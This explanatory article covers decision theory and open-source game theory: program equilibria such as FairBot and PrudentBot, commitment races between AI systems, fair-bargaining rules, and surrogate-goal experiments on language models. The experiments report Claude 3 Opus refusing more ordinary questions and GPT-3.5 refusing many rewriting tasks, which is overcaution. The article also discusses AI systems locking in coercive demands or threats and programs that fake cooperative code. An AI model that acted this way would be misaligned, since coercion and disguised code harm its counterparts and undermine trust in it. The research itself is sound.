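MacAskill writes that many people in the "rationality community", the movement around Less Wrong, take FDT very seriously, but that academic decision theorists don't. Like many causal theorists, he prefers to judge acts and characters separately, applying CDT to both. Demski rejects this separation because he thinks the best decision procedure should also determine the best act.

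Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended that the journal accept a new version after major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. He says his disagreement with FDT wasn't a reason to reject the paper. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear and sometimes inaccurate, especially about CDT and EDT. It also failed to mention two similar proposals by philosophers, David Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

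In 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein also argue for FDT.

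## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate?

An agent who follows FDT has to judge which other systems run the same decision function as she does. In a program game, each player can base her choice on the other's code. She submits a computer program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses for her. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had already studied such games.

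*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the version for the prisoner's dilemma. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs for those acts. A program that never finishes can count as defecting.

The player who chooses a program can follow CDT throughout. The other program reads hers before it acts, so her choice of program causally affects what the other side does, unlike her choice of act in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

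However, she has to use this influence when she chooses which program to submit. Suppose she submits one that applies CDT when it is about to act. By then the other program has already read its code, so her program treats the other's act as fixed and defects. Any program that can analyse hers will foresee this. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a program cooperates after its code has been read, and that the reading is what earns it the benefit. A causal player therefore does best to submit a program that doesn't follow CDT, which is another way of committing herself early.

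### Programs that cooperate with copies

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proposed the same program. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

Suppose the payoffs are again 2, 0, 3 and 1, and a player expects the other to submit CliqueBot. If she submits it too, both programs cooperate and she gets 2. If she submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 1. CDT therefore recommends CliqueBot. The other player can reason the same way, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

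Changing a single character ends the cooperation. Critch gives the example of adding a comment that doesn't affect what the program does. In episode *49* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Oesterheld imagines one player's program cooperating if the two codes are equal and otherwise defecting, while the other's defects if they are different and otherwise cooperates. The rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other. The players would need to agree on the exact text beforehand.

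A looser test of the code doesn't help much. A player could list several acceptable programs, but only ones she already knows about. Her program could instead look for certain words in the other program's code, but those are easy to fake. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for such words, and he thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

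Ideally, a program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run that code to find out, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can also be used to prove facts about what programs do, because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

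Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to be stuck because each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch says that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the problem without hints got it wrong at first.

Let □*P* mean that the statement *P* has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), and let ⊢ mean "proves". Löb's theorem says that if arithmetic proves "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it also proves *P* itself:

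$$\text{If } \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P),\ \text{then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash P$$

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. This is surprising because one might expect it to do so for every *P*.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*. Adding the axiom that *P* is false gives an enlarged system, which proves that *P* has no proof in arithmetic. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, because adding the axiom leads to a contradiction only if arithmetic proves *P*. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so arithmetic proves *P*.

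Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem to two FairBots whose code may differ. Let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If *A* has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □*A* → *B*. Similarly, □*B* → *A*. Arithmetic can prove both of these from the programs' code.
2. If "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then *A* has a proof and so does *B*.
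3. It follows from the first two steps that if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then *A* and *B* are both true. Arithmetic can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

The argument doesn't require the programs to be copies. They can be written in different programming languages, and in many cases they can use different axioms.

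### Can anyone take advantage of FairBot?

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. So it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements about programs. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no such proof, so it defects and gets 1.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot easily proves that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates too. It gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, though some people may think it is to FairBot's credit. They compare an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't, and nobody thinks the patient should repay the virus by infecting her friends. If the payoffs include everything the player cares about, as the prisoner's dilemma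 assumes, they are right that the player would do better to defect.

They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests.

For the second test, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would fail to find a proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and FairBot would cooperate. Peano arithmetic can't rule this out because it can't prove its own consistency.

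The table gives the row program's payoff against each column program.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the unconditional defector in every column, and better in the last two. So a causal player who expects to face one of these five programs has no reason to submit the defector instead.

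But no program does best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes an arbitrary feature of its code. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. It defects against FairBot and PrudentBot but cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet such an opponent in practice, but they haven't found a satisfactory definition of the best program that leaves such opponents out.

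### Proofs of limited length

No computer could run FairBot as described, because no general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once *k* is large enough. Any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate also end up cooperating, if their limits on proof length are high enough and increase sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code.

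*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The paper also uses it to prove that two FairBots with the same sufficiently large limit cooperate.

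The code from Duclaux and colleagues runs to about 159,000 lines, most of it written by AI agents. It covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairings if each program is also paired with itself. The team determined the outcome of 69 of these for large enough limits. One of the 69, FairBot against its mirror image, had been an open problem. The mirror image defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must act differently. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates.

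FairBot's mirror image defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that proves two FairBots cooperate. So whether programs that look for proofs about each other cooperate can depend on which act they require a proof for.

The other nine pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, as does PrudentBot's success when its proofs are limited in length. PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof would fail, and a proof that no short proof exists may itself be too long. If it is, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and even against itself.

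Nobody knows how large *k* must be for two FairBots to cooperate, and Duclaux and colleagues say the full search is computationally impractical. They proved theorems about what the programs would do instead of running them. So the results show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but they don't provide a program people could use today.

### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler way to avoid endless simulation. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's code to see how the opponent would act towards it, and copies that action. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

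When two of these programs play each other, each run either stops, with probability ε, or simulates the other program, which starts another run. The run that stops returns "cooperate", and every earlier run in the chain copies that answer. If ε is 0.1, a chain contains ten runs on average, and the chance that it exceeds fifty is about 0.5 per cent. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 2.

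Suppose one player instead submits a program that cooperates with probability *q*. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the other player's expected payoff is

$$2\left[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q\right] + (1-q) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$$

When ε is 0.1, this equals 1.2 + 0.8*q*. She gets 1.2 if her program always defects and 2 if it always cooperates, so CDT recommends cooperating. Defecting would be better only if ε were above 1/2. With the payoffs in Oesterheld's 2022 paper (3, 0, 4 and 1), the threshold is 2/3.

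Unlike the original FairBot, this program loses a little to unconditional defectors, getting 0.9 instead of 1 when ε is 0.1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Its main advantage over FairBot is that it only needs to run the other program. FairBot needs a proof about what the other program will do, which may be impossible to find if that program is a large neural network.

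### Do different kinds of program cooperate?

Two players who haven't agreed on a method may submit different programs. Oesterheld's 2022 paper considers FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. He shows that any two of these cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them.

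A short proof shows that FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. The grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if the statement that the grounded FairBot cooperates has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

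The grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with an unconditional defector, so it fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require only that the opponent would defect against such a program with at least a certain probability. When ε is 0.1, the grounded FairBot passes only if the required probability is at most 0.9.

These programs cooperate with one another even though their designers had different ideas about how to achieve cooperation. This is good evidence that the programs are less fragile than CliqueBot. However, Oesterheld says on the podcast that nobody has formally defined this kind of robustness. It's also unclear how a program should respond to one that cooperates 95 per cent of the time.

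### Policies written as code

Modern AI systems usually learn policies as neural networks with millions of parameters, which another system can't easily interpret. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write policies as readable source code instead. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a policy that does well against it, and then revises that policy using the payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. The agents take turns doing this. Lin and colleagues report that their method solves several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid.

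They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented related work at a conference in 2025, as the first to use language models this way. The approach is far more practical than searching every proof up to a given length. But a language model can misread code, so the approach doesn't provide the guarantee against exploitation that FairBot gets from its proofs.

### Code that others can't see or trust

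All these programs depend on the players seeing the code that will actually run. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system managing its donations. If the charity kept the code secret instead, nobody could make their own program's behaviour depend on it. Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their model, and they don't think their results apply directly to people.

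Duclaux and colleagues prove that a program game loses its advantage if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but acts differently. If neither program chooses at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program on a few inputs doesn't rule out such a replacement if the program can recognize that its input in the real game is different.

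Partial information may be enough for cooperation, though. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs that received only an imperfect signal of which of eight programs they were facing. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends on the programs and the type of signal.

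### Too many equilibria

Even when the players can see each other's code, mutual defection remains a program equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can't get more than 1. In Hi-Lo, it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always choose Low. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but don't solve those problems. The players still face the problem of equilibrium selection.

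Evolution may help with this. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of the same eight programs, now with full access to each other's code, in which programs that earned more became more common. All 1,000 populations, with randomly chosen starting proportions, ended in full cooperation. When the researchers added two programs that each defect only against one particular opponent, 97.5 per cent of populations ended in full cooperation. But the result depends on which programs are in the population, and two players who meet only once can't rely on evolution to select their programs.

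Some program equilibria are cooperative but unfair. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved that programs that check each other's code can support roughly any combination of payoffs the players could produce that gives each more than she could guarantee herself alone. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 60 per cent of the time, and each would defect if the other player submitted a different program. The first player would get 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first has no reason to change her program, since she would then get at most 1.

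*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that simulation-based programs can't support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. Even without one, they can support many more than Oesterheld's original method does, so the players may still have many equilibria to choose from.

Readable code can also make threats more credible. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer could submit a program that reads the target's code and carries out the threat unless her program pays. If she expects this and follows CDT, she will submit a program that pays. As in the original case, it is an equilibrium for him to threaten and her to pay, but it is also an equilibrium for her to refuse and him to leave her alone.

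## Does refusing threats still work when both sides can commit?

A policy of refusing threats protects a target only if threateners take it into account before they act. A blackmailer could instead commit to making his threat no matter how he expects her to respond. In mechanical blackmail, he could set his program to start by itself and stop only when the money arrives. If the target has also committed to refusing, each of them loses $1,000,000.

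If an agent who follows FDT knows that a blackmailer ignores her policy, she would pay, because refusing would not prevent the threat. But if she pays everyone who ignores her policy, blackmailers gain by ignoring it. She may therefore want to commit to refusing these threats too, before the blackmailer makes his own commitment.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when each side tries to commit before the other. It considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw her steering wheel out the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

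Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 units to divide, and each demands 40, 50 or 60. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they demanded. Otherwise they fight, and the fight destroys everything.

| | Bob demands 40 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Ann demands 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Ann demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

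If Ann binds herself to 60 and Bob learns of this before he chooses, he demands 40, because demanding more would leave him with nothing. Bob can do the same to Ann if he binds himself first, so both have a reason to commit early. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

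This can happen even if neither side is reckless. Let *p* be Ann's probability that Bob will accept 40, and suppose he will otherwise bind himself to 60. She expects 60*p* from demanding 60 and 40 from demanding 40, so she demands 60 if *p* is above 2/3. If Ann and Bob each think the other is 70 per cent likely to accept 40, each expects 42 from demanding 60, so both demand it and get nothing.

Ann could try to avoid the fight by committing to 60 unless Bob has done the same. But if Bob knows that she will back down in that case, he gains by committing to 60 unconditionally. Ann can foresee this, so she has a reason to make her own commitment unconditional.

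Kokotajlo explains that who moves "first" depends on what each agent has learned, not on clock time. If Ann works out by reasoning alone that Bob will bind himself to 60, she has the same reason to accept 40 as if she had watched him do it. This gives her a reason to commit before thinking much about him. Both would benefit if both thought longer, but each can gain by stopping sooner.

Commitments to resist bullying can clash as well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units and Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while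 the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about 67 and Bob about 33. If Ann insists on about 67 and Bob insists on 50, they demand about 117 of the 100 units available, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

People seldom end up in such fights, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is much reassurance about AI systems. A person can hardly make a lifelong commitment on a whim, but a program may only need to change its code. Concern for reputation may also restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

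### Would updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless policy covers every possible observation, including learning that someone else has made a commitment. Researchers disagree about whether agents with such policies would still end up in commitment races.

Optimists expect capable agents to adopt policies that make unfair commitments unprofitable. If Bob commits to demanding 60, Ann will refuse often enough that he would do better asking for 50. It doesn't matter whether he committed before or after she chose her policy, since her response depends only on what he demands. Anyone who foresees this will ask for 50. Ann also has no reason to avoid learning about Bob, because she will respond to whatever she learns as her earlier self would have wanted.

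Sceptics reply that this works only if Bob chooses his demand in response to Ann's policy. An updateless agent judges policies by her prior beliefs. Suppose Ann's prior is that 70 per cent of agents will accept 40 from someone who has committed to demanding 60. She rejects a policy of backing down when others have committed, because it would encourage them to commit. The best policy by her prior may then be to demand 60 whatever she learns. If Bob has the same prior about agents like Ann, he adopts the same policy. When they meet, each can see that the other won't back down, but both keep to their policies and fight.

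Following the same decision theory doesn't necessarily prevent this. Exact copies always make the same demand, so FDT tells both to ask for 50. But two FDT agents may have different priors or model the situation differently, and one's choice may then reveal little about the other's. Kokotajlo adds that adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a reason to adopt one early, when they know least.

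*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), defends the optimistic view. It argues that an agent can take as long as she likes to choose her commitment, provided she doesn't examine the other side's until she has finished. It also proposes a way to limit the damage if the two sides' demands overlap. Suppose each demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other would get above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. If each demanded 60 per cent, the same rule would leave them with 20 per cent each, so the losses are small only when the overlap is small.

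Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Ann has committed to rejecting unfair demands. She would do better to make an exception for anyone who committed to an unfair demand before he could know about the exception, since it can't have encouraged him. But if agents make this exception, anyone who blindly commits to an unfair demand gets what he wants, and the race to commit first starts again.

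The sceptics seem right that Ann's policy can't deter someone whose demand doesn't depend on it. Still, fights need not be common. A demand for 60 fails against everyone who insists on 50, so it is a bad bet when most people do. The danger of fights is greatest when agents commit themselves with mistaken beliefs about how many others will give way.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent that refuses every unfair offer avoids exploitation, but it also loses deals with agents who may only have a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. He assumes that the agent already has some standard of fairness and doesn't say what it should be.

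In Yudkowsky's example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Over four rounds, they get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The second program offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first 9 and the second 14. The first would get 1 more than from mutual defection, but if it accepted, anyone who could read its code would never offer it more. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse. But it could accept a bargain that gave it 10 and the second program 11, because the second would get less than from the fair bargain of 12 each. Both would still get more than 8.

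An agent can apply the same principle to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer by refusing at random. Suppose Bob proposes how to divide 100 units, and neither he nor Ann gets anything if she refuses. Ann thinks 50 each is fair, but Bob proposes to keep 60. If she accepts with probability *q*, he expects 60*q*, which is less than 50 when *q* is below 5/6. She therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, such as 0.83. Bob then expects 49.8 and Ann expects 33.2, so he would have done better to offer her half.

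The more Bob demands, the more often Ann has to refuse. The averages below assume she accepts as often as she can without letting Bob gain by asking for more than 50. In fact she would accept slightly less often, so that asking for more would lose him a little.

| Bob asks to keep | Limit on Ann's chance of accepting | Bob's average | Ann's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
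| 60 | 0.833 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 0.714 | 50 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 0.625 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 0.556 | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

If Ann always accepted 40, Bob would have no reason to offer her more. If she always refused it, she would get nothing from anyone who sincerely thought 40 was her fair share. Refusing at random discourages unfair offers but still sometimes earns her something when people make them.

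This also makes threats from committed blackmailers less costly. In mechanical blackmail, if the target pays with a probability just under 0.999, the blackmailer still loses on average by starting his program. If he has committed to starting it anyway, she loses about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refuses. But to calculate this probability, she has to know what carrying out the threat would cost him. If it would cost him almost nothing, she has to refuse nearly every time.

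When two people honestly disagree about what is fair, the rule wastes part of what they could have shared. Even if Bob sincerely believes he deserves 60, Ann has to refuse about one time in six, because if she made an exception for sincere people, others would have a reason to adopt or fake the same belief. If Ann always accepted, Bob would get 60 and she would get 40, but under the rule they average only 49.8 and 33.2.

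Yudkowsky suggests that each side list bargains, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later bargain is worse for both sides and less fair to the side making the list. If their ideas of fairness are not too different, the two lists should meet at a bargain much better than no agreement.

A reader of the post proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the *other* considers its fair share. Bob would get 50 and Ann 40, so they would lose only 10. But Bob's 50 wouldn't depend on what he thought Ann deserved, so he would lose nothing by claiming she deserved less. Yudkowsky's rule prevents this because each further reduction in Ann's share also reduces Bob's. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited.

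All these rules require at least one player to be free to accept less than she thinks fair. They can't help if Ann and Bob have both already committed to demanding 60.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing what anyone demands. One way is to use a surrogate goal, an extra goal that someone gives to an agent acting for her so that others will threaten that goal instead of something she cares about. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

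*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who leaves some decisions to an AI agent. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the business leaves the local market. The owner can instruct the agent to care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing the advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the agent refuses, the competitor burns $100 and the owner suffers no harm.

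For example, suppose that leaving the market would cost the owner $300, the advertising would cost her $1,000, and the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time. A threat to advertise costs her 0.7 × $300 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $510 on average. A threat to burn money costs her only 0.7 × $300 = $210.

The agent must not become more willing to refuse just because the new threat is harmless to the owner, or the competitor will go back to threatening to advertise. If the agent responds to both threats exactly the same way, the competitor has no reason to prefer either. DiGiovanni therefore describes making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. The competitor also has to believe the agent has this goal.

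Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni defines informally as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Another example is simulated conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob have both committed to demanding 60 of 100 units, and each would be equally likely to win a fight that destroyed all 100. They could agree in advance to simulate the fight and give the simulated winner all 100 units. Each would then expect 50 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni suggests that single combat between champions may be a historical precedent.

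Ann and Bob can benefit from this without agreeing on a fair division, and neither has to demand less. But making conflict less destructive may tempt them to demand more. If a fight would destroy everything, demanding 60 is better for Ann than accepting 40 only if she thinks Bob is more than 2/3 likely to give way. If the fight is simulated, she expects at least 50 from demanding 60, so she prefers to demand 60 however unlikely he is to give way. Bob may refuse to take part if he expects this.

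DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure Bob. Participation independence requires Ann to make the same demand whether or not Bob agrees to simulated conflict. Foreknowledge independence requires her to make the demand she would have made if she had known in advance that he wouldn't agree. If Ann demands 60 whether or not Bob agrees, but would have demanded 50 had she known he wouldn't, she meets the first condition but not the second. Which condition is needed is an open question. Either could be hard to verify, because Bob has to know what Ann would have done in a situation that didn't arise.

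The timing of a surrogate goal may matter for the same reason. If an agent adopts the goal before deciding what to demand, it has something to lose when others carry out threats against the goal. If its owner fixes the demands first, knowing that the threats will no longer hurt her, she may demand too much.

Ann and Bob may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents will each choose to take part in the same improvement. Their result assumes that the agents commit independently, can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect to be punished for taking part. These assumptions leave out much of what makes a commitment race dangerous, such as an agent's hope of influencing others by committing first.

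### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

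The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how likely each model was to give in to the threat. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote more detailed prompts to get more varied responses and to discourage the models from giving in to pointless threats.

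The paper compares four methods:

1. A single prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, teaches a model to respond to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary ones.
3. A three-step procedure asks a model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks it to respond to the rewritten scenario. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
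4. The fourth method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers mainly compared the model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before they applied a method with its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. Fine-tuning brought these probabilities closest together, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left the responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. When that model used the three-step procedure, it refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

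A surrogate goal could also make an agent waste resources on preventing people from burning money when nobody has made a threat. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 other scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' probability of doing so by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, fine-tuning by about 9, and the single prompt by a little over 5, or by more than 10 when the models did not reason in writing first. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more questions. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, since a model that finds no surrogate threat in the first step then answers the original question as usual.

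Even models that are now several generations old could imitate a surrogate goal fairly well in simple scenarios. But the experiments tested only the targets of threats, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, switch to threatening it, or demand more because of it. The models could also only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real business might respond to a threat of negative advertising by planning a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.
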